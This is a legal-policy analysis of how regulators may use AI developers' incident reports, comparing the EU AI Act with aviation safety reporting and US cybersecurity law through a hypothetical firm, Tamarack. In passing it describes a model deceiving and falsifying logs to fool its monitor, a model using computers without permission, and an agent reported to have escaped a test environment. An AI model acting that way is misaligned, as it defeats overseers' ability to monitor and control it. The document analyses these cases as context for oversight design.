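The Code adds no limits on how the AI Office may use this information. Its transparency chapter repeats that requests for documentation must state a purpose and cover only what the AI Office strictly needs, but Article 78 remains the main protection. One of the Code's objectives, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is to enable the AI Office "to assess compliance", so a signatory has little reason to be surprised if the AI Office uses its reports for that.

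### What officials may demand, and who else gets it

Under Article 91, the AI Office may also request the documentation that a developer must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The office could request Tamarack's forty-page investigation if it concerned a model that the act covers.

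The act's protection of source code depends on the type of system and, for general-purpose models, on the purpose of the evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 74* lets national regulators see the code of a high-risk system, such as hiring software, only after a reasoned request. They must need the code to assess whether the system conforms to the act, and they must have exhausted other tests and documents or found them insufficient. For a general-purpose model, Article 92 allows the Commission to request source code when it evaluates the model. If the evaluation concerns compliance, an Article 91 request must first have produced too little information. The act doesn't require this step for evaluations of systemic risk.

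Developers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to national regulators under Article 73. The regulator must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. Most of the requirements for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 or August 2028, so there will probably be few reports before then.

Other agencies can also use what a regulator learns about high-risk systems. Under Article 77, bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality agencies, can obtain documentation they need for their own work. Since the July amendment, they get it through the regulator, which may have to request it from the developer. National regulators must also tell competition authorities each year about anything that might interest them. A company could therefore hand over a document for an AI safety check, and an equality agency could then use it in a discrimination case.

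If a national regulator can't finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the general-purpose model inside, it may ask the AI Office for that information. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. A regulator examining a bank's credit-scoring product could get part of Tamarack's file this way.

### The same office receives reports and imposes fines

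The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and must entrust this work to the AI Office. The staff who read an incident report can therefore evaluate the model, ask the developer to withdraw it, and prepare a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California, by contrast, sends reports to an agency that can't sue. The EU took a different approach in aviation, where the law limits how authorities may use incident reports against the people who file them.

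The Digital Omnibus added one express use limitation. Information that the AI Office collects under the new Article 75a "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". But Article 75a covers AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model, not the model itself. If Tamarack sells a chatbot, the AI Office could learn about a faulty monitor by supervising the chatbot or the underlying model, but the use limitation would apply only if it learned by supervising the chatbot.

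Even that limitation wouldn't protect Tamarack from a fine under the act, because enforcing the act is one of its purposes. Under a related provision, confidentiality doesn't stop the AI Office from using information "necessary to prove an infringement". Officials are still working out the procedure for these cases. Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to draft rules for AI systems.

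act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm doubts whether this will hold in practice but compares it with EU data protection law, under which reporting a data breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. "Automatically" is an important qualification. British Airways reported a breach in 2018, and the British regulator fined it £20 million two years later under the same EU rules.

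Germany's data protection act goes further than the EU required. It allows officials to use a company's breach notification in a fines case against that company only if the company consents. Member states might try something similar for the AI Act fines they impose themselves, but they couldn't bind the AI Office.

The act also gives some companies credit for reporting their own violations. When national regulators set a fine, they should consider how they learned of the infringement and whether the company notified them. The same rule applies when the AI Office fines the maker of an AI system. Article 101, which governs fines on model developers, does not include this rule. It lists the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and any commitments the developer has made.

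This omission could discourage reporting. Suppose Tamarack has an annual turnover of €10 billion, so the maximum fine is €300 million, and a report has a 50 percent chance of exposing the lapsed log reviews. If the Commission would impose the maximum fine whether or not the company had reported, the expected fine from reporting is €150 million, and staying silent has a lower expected fine if the chance of discovery without a report is below 50 percent. If the Commission halved the fine for companies that reported, that chance would have to be below 25 percent.

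The Commission could probably announce such a discount without new legislation, because Article 101 of the AI Act already requires proportionate fines. The Commission has long done something similar in cartel cases, where the first company to confess can avoid a fine entirely. Unlike an enforcement bar, a discount would still let the AI Office act on reports.

### Protection from fines in sandboxes

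The act protects companies from fines in one narrow setting, the *regulatory sandbox*, a program in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Each member state must have a sandbox running, or take part in a shared one, by August 2, 2027. The July amendment also lets the AI Office set up an EU-level sandbox for the AI systems it supervises, with priority access for smaller companies.

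Under Article 57, authorities may not fine a participant for violating the AI Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws only if the regulators responsible for them took an active part and gave guidance. The participant remains liable for damage to third parties. If it can't adequately reduce a significant risk, the authority can suspend the tests.

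A sandbox might not have protected Tamarack even if it had tested its unreleased system in one. A sensible sandbox plan would have included the weekly log reviews, and a company that skipped them would have broken the plan. Sandboxes therefore protect a company that follows its plan but breaks another rule of the act, with much less protection for one that breaks its own promise and then admits it.

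Sandboxes have an unusual limit on onward sharing. At the end of a sandbox, the authority writes an exit report. The Commission may see the report only if the company agrees, and it may be published only if both the company and the authority agree. Incident reports under Article 55 have no such consent rule.

### What EU competition courts did with purpose limits

EU courts haven't yet had to decide what the AI Act's references to "purpose" mean, but they have decided similar questions in competition law, where the Commission also collects confidential business information, shares it with national authorities and imposes fines. Regulation 17, which governed those cases, restricted the use of information from the Commission's requests and inspections to "the purpose of the relevant request or investigation".

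*Dow Benelux NV v Commission of the European Communities* (European Court of Justice, 1989) began with inspections in October 1983, when the Commission was looking for a cartel in polypropylene, a plastic. Information its inspectors found at other companies led the Commission to inspect a Dutch subsidiary of Dow in January 1987 over two other plastics, PVC and polyethylene. Dow argued that the Commission had used the 1983 information for a forbidden purpose.

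The court ruled against Dow. It agreed that the Commission couldn't rely on documents from one investigation as evidence in an unrelated one, but held that the Commission could open a new inquiry to check or add to information that it "happened to obtain". The court reasoned that forbidding this would go beyond what companies' rights required and would hinder the Commission's work without justification.

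Three years later, the European Court of Justice considered what happens when a different authority gets the information. *Dirección General de Defensa de la Competencia v Asociación Española de Banca* (1992) concerned a Spanish case against a banking association and seven banks over their services and commissions. The banks said the case arose from documents they had given the Commission, which had passed copies to Spain as the regulation required. Some were answers to the Commission's questions, and others were part of a form the banks had filed to get their agreements cleared or exempted.

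The court held that national authorities couldn't use either kind of document as evidence, even to apply the same EU competition rules. One reason was fairness. The Commission had to state the purpose of each request, and a company couldn't defend itself properly if another authority later used its answer in a different proceeding. The other reason was professional secrecy, which the court interpreted as restricting use as well as disclosure. Officials may use confidential information only for the purpose for which they obtained it, unless a law expressly allows another use.

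But the authorities did not have to suffer "acute amnesia" about what they had read. They could use the documents to decide to open a case, and then prove the same facts with evidence gathered under national law.

The form was a harder case because Regulation 17 limited the use of answers to requests but not of forms that companies filed on their own initiative. Spain argued that it could use anything the regulation didn't protect. The court disagreed because secrecy and the right to a fair defense still applied, and the form mentioned only the Commission's procedures. Filing the form also gave a company immunity from fines for later conduct that stayed within the activity it had described, and the company would have gained much less from filing if Spain could use the form to punish it.

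Under these cases, the second authority may not use the company's document as evidence, but it may openly use the document as a lead to find other evidence. This protection is much weaker than the American rule in *Kastigar*, which also bars derivative use. The European rule still has some value, because the second authority has to use its own powers, state its own purpose and give the company a chance to respond.

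It has much less value when officials don't need evidence. In the European Court of Justice case *Samenwerkende Elektriciteits-Produktiebedrijven (SEP) NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1994), SEP, a Dutch electricity company, had signed a contract to buy Norwegian gas. Its usual supplier was Gasunie, which the Dutch state half owned. The Commission demanded the contract for a competition inquiry, and SEP feared that a copy would be sent to the Dutch ministry that oversaw Gasunie.

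The court accepted that a use limitation wouldn't protect SEP, because officials who had read a rival's prices couldn't realistically disregard them when setting Gasunie's commercial policy. The effective protection was to control the transfer of documents. If a company claims that a document contains business secrets that national authorities shouldn't see, the Commission must hear the company and give it time to go to court before sending the document. SEP still lost its appeal because it had challenged the demand for the contract rather than a decision to pass it on.

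Purpose limits can also give way to the needs of national courts. In *Postbank v Commission* (1996, available on BAILII), a lower EU court interpreted Regulation 17's use limitation in light of the Commission's duty to assist those courts. So the limitation didn't stop companies from producing the Commission's documents in private lawsuits.

### Would the same reasoning apply to AI reports?

Much of the court's reasoning in the Spanish banks case would probably apply to the AI Act. The court relied on professional secrecy, which the EU treaties still require of the Commission's staff. Article 91 of the AI Act requires a request for information to state its purpose, as Regulation 17 did, and Article 78 requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. A national consumer agency that received Tamarack's answer would therefore have trouble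 using it as evidence in a consumer case.

The Commission's lawyers could respond that the EU wrote a use limitation for AI systems in 2026 and chose not to write one for models. That argument is reasonable, but Spain made a similar one and lost in 1992.

A better objection is that the court's rule allows exceptions where a law expressly permits another use. The AI Act contains several such permissions, including access for fundamental-rights bodies and yearly reports to competition authorities. The court's point about bargains also doesn't apply to Tamarack, because the banks got immunity for filing their form, while Tamarack would get nothing for filing an incident report that the law requires.

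None of these cases would stop the AI Office from using Tamarack's reports to enforce the AI Act. The banks could object because a different authority was using their documents in a different proceeding. If the AI Office asks about a monitor to assess compliance and then fines the company because the monitor didn't comply, it has used the answer for the purpose it stated.

### The first requests

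Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a developer. Under the act's rules on AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", though it mustn't mislead the AI Office if it does answer. Article 91 has no voluntary version, and a model developer that fails to comply risks a fine.

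According to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), the Commission confirmed on September 1 that it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, some about safety and others about copyright. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. The AI Office had judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

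This episode, like the California allegations about OpenAI's answers, is only weak evidence that companies withhold information from officials who can punish them. But it illustrates an advantage of combining the roles, because an office that can impose fines can compel an answer when the voluntary one is inadequate.

Legal experts dispute whether the act applies to these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI's agent escaped from a testing environment, and the act excludes testing before release. If that exclusion covers the escape, the AI Office may have had no right to a report. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai (高, 2026).

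The same article describes new channels for the public, whistleblowers, and companies that build on AI models to alert the AI Office. As in California, these channels make a company's own report less important as evidence.

The AI Office has also begun to discuss incidents with outsiders. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, on November 16 the office updated the act's Advisory Forum on enforcement and presented a review of recent developments that included incidents. The forum's two chairs come from a civil-society group and an AI company. If such a review drew on confidential reports, it could identify developers in the same way as California's yearly count.

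### Tamarack's answer

Suppose in April the AI Office asks Tamarack how it monitors the model it sells in Europe and whether it follows its published framework. The same monitoring program and weekly log reviews cover both of the company's models. Tamarack can argue that the unreleased model's deception is outside the act, but not as a way to hide ten missed reviews of the European model's logs.

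A company also can't refuse to answer because the facts are damaging. In *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, another competition case from 1989, the European Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts even if they were incriminating, but couldn't force a company to admit an infringement. The AI Office could therefore demand the review schedule and the employee's warning from January, but it probably couldn't make Tamarack state that it had broken the law.

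Once the AI Office has the answer, other officials may want it. The table assumes that courts would extend the competition cases to the AI Act.

| Who wants Tamarack's answer | How they could get it | What they could probably do with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office staff enforcing the AI Act | They already have it | Use it as evidence for a fine |
| The Commission's competition department | From colleagues in the same institution | Open an inquiry, but not use it as evidence |
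| A national regulator investigating a high-risk product that contains the model | By a reasoned request to the AI Office | Use whatever bears on that product |
| A national consumer agency | Perhaps through an exchange between authorities | Open a case and gather its own evidence |
| A ministry choosing an AI supplier | No express route | Nothing lawfully, but its officials couldn't forget what they had read |
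| A regulator outside the EU | Under a confidentiality arrangement | Whatever the arrangement allows |

Tamarack's best chance to influence these transfers is before they happen. Following the SEP case, it could mark the parts of its answer that contain business secrets and name the ministries that shouldn't see them, such as one that owns shares in a competitor. The AI Office might then have to hear its objections before sending those parts on. The AI Act doesn't clearly require the AI Office to warn a company that hasn't done this.

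When the AI Office closes the case, it should delete the answer unless the purpose it gave in April still requires keeping it. A national regulator with a copy must also delete it once its own purpose no longer requires it, which could be years later. Article 78 doesn't bind a foreign regulator, so the company would have to rely on any deletion date the Commission had negotiated.

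## Aviation: reports sent to an agency with no power to punish

The EU's AI Office receives developers' reports and can also fine the developers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines American pilots, tried a similar arrangement in 1975, when it asked pilots to report their own mistakes. Few did, and within a year the FAA was paying NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports instead.

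NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Its protections have lasted for fifty years, although no statute creates most of them.

### Why the FAA gave up its own program

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport and hit a Virginia mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning anyone else's. *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (Finlayson and Ims, 1983), a study of whether aviation's approach would suit nuclear plants, adds that United had also told the FAA.

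In the late 1960s the FAA promised not to punish pilots who reported near collisions, but most didn't trust the promise and few responded. Its 1975 program offered to waive discipline for people who reported promptly, except in cases of crime, accident, recklessness, willful misconduct or gross negligence. Reynard, who directed the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that it soon became obvious that the aviation community was uneasy about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules.

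The FAA signed an agreement with NASA in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) recorded 1,464 reports in the first quarter. NASA sent 130 alerts about possible hazards and received replies to 108, of which 70 described action under way.

Both programs offered a waiver, so the jump in reports is fairly good evidence that it matters who receives them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Finlayson and Ims say that "very few" people reported to the FAA's program but give no number, and because NASA also won support by giving pilots, controllers and airlines a say in how the system ran.

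### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot misreads an altitude and descends 1,000 feet too low before a controller notices. She can report the mistake to NASA online or by mail, or her airline can forward the report she filed at work. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and Reynard describe what happens next.

1. **Screening.** Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA with her name attached. Reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, and to the FAA. NASA doesn't screen for violations of flying rules.
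2. **Alert.** If the report reveals an urgent hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA warns whoever can fix it without saying who reported it.
3. **Follow-up call.** An analyst may phone the pilot to ask what happened and why. The analyst may not check her account with anyone else.
4. **Removal of identity.** Analysts delete the names of people and companies, along with aircraft numbers and anything else that could identify her.
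5. **Return of the strip.** The top of the form, which carries her name and address, is a detachable strip. NASA stamps it with the date, sends it back to her and keeps no copy.
6. **Publication and destruction.** Analysts code selected reports and add them to a public database. NASA destroys the originals. According to FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20 percent of reports enter the database.

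The strip gives the pilot proof that she reported, and NASA keeps nothing that would let it identify her to anyone else. This retention limit is much stricter than the EU AI Act's, which lets the authority decide when it no longer needs the data. But it also means analysts can't ask her new questions a year later.

### A ban on enforcement use and a separate waiver

Under a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, the FAA may not use ASRS reports "or information derived therefrom" in any enforcement action, except information about accidents or crimes. The ban therefore also covers leads taken from a report, while H.R. 9477 leaves the courts to decide whether its own limits cover them.

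NASA and the FAA also avoid most disputes about where evidence came from. In its circular on the system, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises that it won't seek reports and that NASA won't release them to the FAA. An investigator who has never seen the pilot's report can't have built a case on it. But California's emergency office may forward Tamarack's report to the attorney general, and nothing stops her from asking for it.

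The FAA can still act on what it learns elsewhere. If the controller reports the low descent, the FAA can open a case against the pilot and find that she broke a rule. It will waive the fine or license suspension if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA hasn't found her in violation in the previous five years.
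- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

She can use the strip to prove that she filed the report. The waiver covers only the penalty, and the finding of a violation still goes on her record, according to AOPA, a pilots' association.

Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably work without the waiver but not without the ban on use. In 1979 the FAA narrowed the waiver, after a controversy over whether reporters needed it at all, and adopted the regulation that contains the ban. Reynard believed that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting program. That is one director's judgment, but it's a useful warning to anyone drafting a generous immunity for AI developers. A legislature may repeal the whole scheme after the first case in which a company seems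 to escape deserved punishment.

These protections have a weak legal basis. The FAA could amend section 91.25 through ordinary rulemaking. The waiver is in the circular, which says it does not have the force of law. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing on the program's paperwork, cites the circular and the regulation as the grounds for its promise of confidentiality, and relies on general exemptions to refuse public-records requests for names.

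Pilots probably trust the system because the agencies have kept their word for so long and would lose a lot by breaking it. Reporting is voluntary, so pilots could stop the day after a breach. An advisory committee drawn from across aviation also monitors the program, and when Finlayson and Ims studied the program, a security group within the committee periodically checked that NASA was protecting reporters' identities. NASA's 2025 filing drew 640 public comments, which NASA describes as overwhelmingly supportive. An AI developer that must report by law could respond to a breach only by writing less, so it needs a firmer legal guarantee than pilots do.

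### Two million reports

By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. It generally gets more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in its early days. According to NASA's filing, the contract costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report.

Both agencies say that no one has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. There is no obvious reason to doubt this, although it is their own account and a quiet leak could have gone unnoticed. NASA also can't prevent people from recognizing an event they were involved in. A controller who handled a flight, for example, might recognize it in the database even if the report names no one.

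The volume of reports is a much weaker measure of safety. Intake fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but that doesn't show that each flight had become safer. When reports surged in 2023, NASA called it a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but if people take a rise to mean better reporting and a fall to mean fewer hazards, they will treat any change as good news. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), which covers smaller operators, more carefully suggests that a drop from 210 reports in January to 146 in June could reflect better safety, the season or less reporting.

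The reports are also voluntary and unverified. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper making the case for confidential reporting, warns that they aren't a representative sample of what happens in the air, though people sometimes treat them as one. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". So the figures show that people will admit mistakes to a neutral agency in very large numbers. It is plausible but unproven that flying would be more dangerous without those reports.

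Reports also improve safety only if somebody acts on them, and NASA has no authority to fix anything. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. According to AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, helicopters and airplanes were reported to have come close together near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that the FAA had access to voluntary safety reports over a three-year period and did not act on them. Limits on punishment don't explain that failure, since the FAA was free to move the helicopter route.

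### Programs that include the regulator

NASA estimates in its filing that airlines now forward 107,100 of the 126,000 ASRS reports it receives each year. Many of these begin in an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which an airline's employees report to a committee that typically has one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA.

The FAA therefore sees these reports, so the protection depends on what it promises to do with them. If a report is the only source of information about a violation, the FAA takes no action. If other evidence exists, it issues only a warning notice or letter of correction. The airline can't use the report for discipline, but it may require retraining. The program excludes crimes and intentional violations.

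The committee can fix problems quickly because it includes the people who run the airline. But NASA's paper warns that employees may hold back and that a company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad. Finlayson and Ims raised the same concern about nuclear plants in 1983, warning that each manager who reviewed a report on its way up would polish away some of its "abrasive edges of fact".

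By the end of 2008, pilots' reporting programs at American, Delta, US Airways and Comair had stopped, mainly because unions and managers disagreed over when an airline could discipline a pilot who had reported. The FAA's promise still held, but pilots also had to trust their employers. Each program needed the agreement of the FAA, the airline and the union, so any one of them could end it by refusing to renew. American and Delta later restarted their programs.

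In the other large program, flight-data monitoring, an airline routinely downloads recordings from its aircraft and looks for events such as landing approaches that were too fast. Under 14 CFR 13.401, an airline with an approved program gives the FAA aggregate data. The FAA may not use the data in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The regulation doesn't mention information derived from the data, so it gives less protection than section 91.25 against the FAA using the data to find other evidence.

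AI developers should probably pay more attention to this rule than to ASRS, because it protects a company and covers machine records much like Tamarack's activity logs. The rule also lets the FAA withdraw its approval, and with it the protection, if an airline fails to correct the problems it finds.

Another FAA program shows how leniency toward companies can go wrong. Airlines that disclose their own violations can avoid a civil penalty if they stop the violation at once and fix its cause. In March 2007, Southwest disclosed that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on dozens of aircraft. It then kept flying them for days, and an FAA supervisor knew. Two FAA inspectors told Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. An AI regulator that meets the same five companies every month could easily become just as lenient.

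### Lawsuits after crashes

None of the FAA's promises bind the families of crash victims. In December 1995, an American Airlines flight hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, and 159 people died. American refused to give the plaintiffs 23 documents from its safety action program. The judge in *In re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on Dec. 20, 1995* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 1997) created a limited privilege for such reports because he feared that forced disclosure would permanently discourage reporting. Plaintiffs could get the reports only by showing a specific need for information they couldn't find elsewhere.

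Other federal courts didn't follow him. In August 2006, Comair Flight 5191 took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. The plaintiffs wanted to use Comair's ASAP reports to show that the airline had been lax about safety. The FAA, Southwest and a national pilots' union filed briefs against disclosure, as Claims Journal (2008) reported. Comair argued that the program would "wither and die" without a privilege.

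The judge ordered disclosure in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, KY, August 27, 2006* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky, 2008). Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) sets out his reasons. The statute Comair relied on keeps voluntarily submitted safety information from the general public, and giving reports to plaintiffs under a confidentiality order doesn't release them to the public. FAA regulations also let the agency disclose such information under a court order. The judge wrote that if disclosure endangered air safety, the industry should ask the FAA or Congress to change the rules. Comair handed over the reports the following month, according to AIN (2008).

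A third court, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York, agreed in 2013 in *In re Air Crash Near Clarence Center, New York*, a case about a crash near Buffalo that killed 50 people. The judge noted that Congress had protected cockpit voice recordings but not ASAP reports, and declined to add a privilege that Congress had left out. In 2012, Congress had exempted ASAP reports and flight data from public-records requests to the FAA but did not create a privilege against discovery in lawsuits.

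Plaintiffs also have a serious argument against a broad privilege. Teich, who represented victims of the Lexington crash, observes in *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* (2023) that important facts often first emerge in pretrial discovery, even though the NTSB investigates crashes publicly. A privilege covering everything an airline learned about its own failings would hide some of those facts from the people with the strongest reason to look for them.

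The reporting programs survived these rulings, although Comair had predicted that they wouldn't. Airlines still forward more than 100,000 reports a year to NASA. Pilots may care more about their licenses and jobs than about their employer's liability, since the airline or its insurer usually pays the damages. An AI developer such as Tamarack would be both the reporter and the defendant, so it would have much more reason than a pilot to worry about lawsuits.

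Deletion protects ASRS reports better than any privilege, because the pilot's original report no longer exists by the time a plaintiff subpoenas NASA for it. But deletion doesn't protect the copy her airline kept. H.R. 9477 would expressly bar plaintiffs from demanding a report in discovery, as the Lexington judge suggested Congress do. SB 53 has no such bar, so AI developers are in roughly the same position as Comair was.

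### Europe's rule for mandatory reports

Reporting to ASRS and ASAP is voluntary, but most of the AI laws make reporting mandatory. EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, is a closer match because it requires pilots, engineers, controllers and others to report listed safety events, normally within 72 hours. Airlines must pass the reports to a national authority.

Article 15 forbids authorities and companies to use the information to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than maintaining or improving aviation safety. Under Article 16, a member state may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent violation that it knows about only because someone reported it. If it does bring disciplinary or administrative proceedings, it can't use the report against the person who filed it or anyone named in it. Employers may not retaliate either.

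The Article 16 protections do not cover willful misconduct or a specifically defined form of gross negligence. The latter requires a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility, which together cause foreseeable damage or seriously compromise safety. National criminal law also takes priority over the duty to refrain from proceedings, so a prosecutor in some countries could still open a case after a fatal error.

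Somebody has to read the report to decide whether the exception for gross negligence applies, so a cautious pilot might leave out the detail that makes her mistake look worst. ASRS has less of this problem because its exclusions depend mostly on whether a crime or an accident occurred, not on how careless the pilot was.

The EU therefore already requires aviation safety reports while limiting their use, but it chose not to do the same for AI. If the AI Act had a clause like Article 15, the AI Office could order Tamarack to repair its monitor, because that would improve safety, but it couldn't use the company's incident report to justify a fine.

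| Program | First government recipient | Who gets protection | Main exceptions | Can crash victims' lawyers get the reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | Anyone who reports | Crimes and accidents | Not from NASA, which destroys the originals |
| ASAP | The FAA, through a committee | Employees | Crimes and intentional violations | Usually yes, by court order |
| Flight-data monitoring | The FAA, in aggregate form | The airline and its employees | Criminal or deliberate acts | Possibly, since the rule limits only the FAA |
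| Regulation 376/2014 | A national aviation authority | Mainly individuals | Willful misconduct and gross negligence | Depends on national law |

### What would work for AI

A neutral recipient is probably the easiest feature to copy. NASA suited the role because it neither disciplines pilots nor competes with airlines, and it wanted the data for research. A standards or research agency could fill that role for AI if the law also barred it from forwarding identifiable reports to enforcers. The Pentagon is less suitable because it buys AI models.

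Anonymity is much harder to copy. Airlines and private pilots make tens of thousands of flights a day, so deleting a name and flight number usually hides the pilot well. Finlayson and Ims doubted that this would work for the 75 nuclear plants then operating in the United States. With five large AI developers, readers could work out which one a report came from. California's yearly count has the same problem, but it is worse for incident reports because a useful account contains far more clues than a number.

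Even a carefully anonymized alert could lead to a penalty. Suppose a neutral office warns that models can falsify the logs their monitors rely on. The attorney general could then subpoena the log-review records of all five companies and find Tamarack's missing weeks. To prevent this, a ban on derivative use would have to cover the alerts as well as the reports, and so restrict what she may do with a public document. Legislators might reasonably refuse to go that far and accept that some warnings will lead to investigations.

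The waiver would need redesigning too. The FAA's waiver appeals to pilots because the FAA punishes them. AI laws mostly punish companies, so an engineer at Tamarack gains nothing from a promise not to fine her. She is more likely to fear losing her job, and would need the kind of protection from her employer that Regulation 376/2014 provides. Finlayson and Ims found the same mismatch in nuclear power, where regulators usually penalized utilities. They suggested giving plants limited waivers based on how much their staff took part in reporting. This would reward managers for encouraging reports, though it might also reward them for encouraging trivial ones.

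If legislators offered developers the FAA's terms, Tamarack probably couldn't get the penalty for its lapsed log reviews waived. The team chose to stop the reviews, so the violation wasn't inadvertent, and the company knew about it for far longer than 10 days. That seems like the right result. The model's deception is different because Tamarack discovered it in March and could report it promptly. The FAA's conditions therefore distinguish the lapsed reviews from the deception about as well as a new rule written for AI would.

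Aviation also keeps confidential reporting separate from mandatory accident reporting. ASRS doesn't protect accounts of accidents, and filing with NASA doesn't excuse anyone from other required reports. A legislature could let regulators use mandatory reports of serious AI incidents for enforcement and add a protected channel for events that don't meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. Most of the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI would belong in the protected channel. Wei and Heim also suggest separate systems for learning and accountability.

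A protected channel for AI would still receive very few reports by aviation's standards. Reynard found that analysts can find a serious problem by combining reports that look trivial alone, and this is harder with a hundred reports than with a hundred thousand. But with a hundred reports, $3 million a year would allow $30,000 per report, enough for experts to examine logs and test fixes, which NASA's analysts can't do. An AI office that investigated reports this way would have to keep the developer's name until it finished. The file would need strong legal protection during the investigation, when the attorney general would most want to see it.

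## Cybersecurity: bans on regulatory use that have exceptions and can expire

NASA protects pilots mainly by keeping their identifiable reports away from the FAA. American cybersecurity law instead sends what companies share to seven federal agencies, including the Justice Department, and protects the companies with rules on how those agencies may use it. The main law also expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress missed two of the first three deadlines.

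### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The 2015 Act encourages companies to share *cyber threat indicators*, which are technical details of an attack or weakness, such as the address of a malicious website or a way to defeat a security control. Sharing is voluntary, and companies that follow the Act's procedures are immune from lawsuits over the sharing itself. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs the main federal system for exchanging indicators.

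Govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires a company to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat before sharing an indicator, either by hand or with software. The duty covers only what the company knows to be personal at the time, so a company that overlooks a name doesn't break the rule. This requirement protects customers and employees more than the company. If Tamarack shared the method its model used to fool the monitor, it would leave out the name of the engineer who noticed.

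Federal agencies may keep, disclose or use an indicator "solely for" these purposes:

- protecting computer systems
- identifying a threat, its source or a security vulnerability
- responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm
- responding to a serious threat to a child
- preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes that arise from a specific threat of death, injury or economic harm, along with listed crimes such as fraud, hacking, espionage and theft of trade secrets

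The 2015 Act forbids federal agencies from using indicators for any purpose it doesn't list, so a procurement officer couldn't lawfully consult one when choosing a supplier. Agencies also can't make a contract conditional on a company's sharing indicators. H.R. 9477 has no closed list of permitted uses.

Prosecutors could still use an indicator from Tamarack to investigate the company, because the listed crimes include violations of the main federal hacking law and Tamarack's model ran jobs on computers it had no permission to use. They would struggle to prove that Tamarack intended the intrusion.

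A separate clause of the 2015 Act bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using indicators to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including through enforcement actions. The skipped log reviews violated SB 53, so they would fall outside that ban. H.R. 9477 has a similar ban but omits the word "lawful", so it could cover them. Even under the 2015 Act, Tamarack could argue to a federal agency that the closed list of permitted uses doesn't include penalizing broken safety promises. That argument is weaker against a state attorney general, because the Act says that states "may" use indicators for the listed purposes but doesn't expressly forbid other uses.

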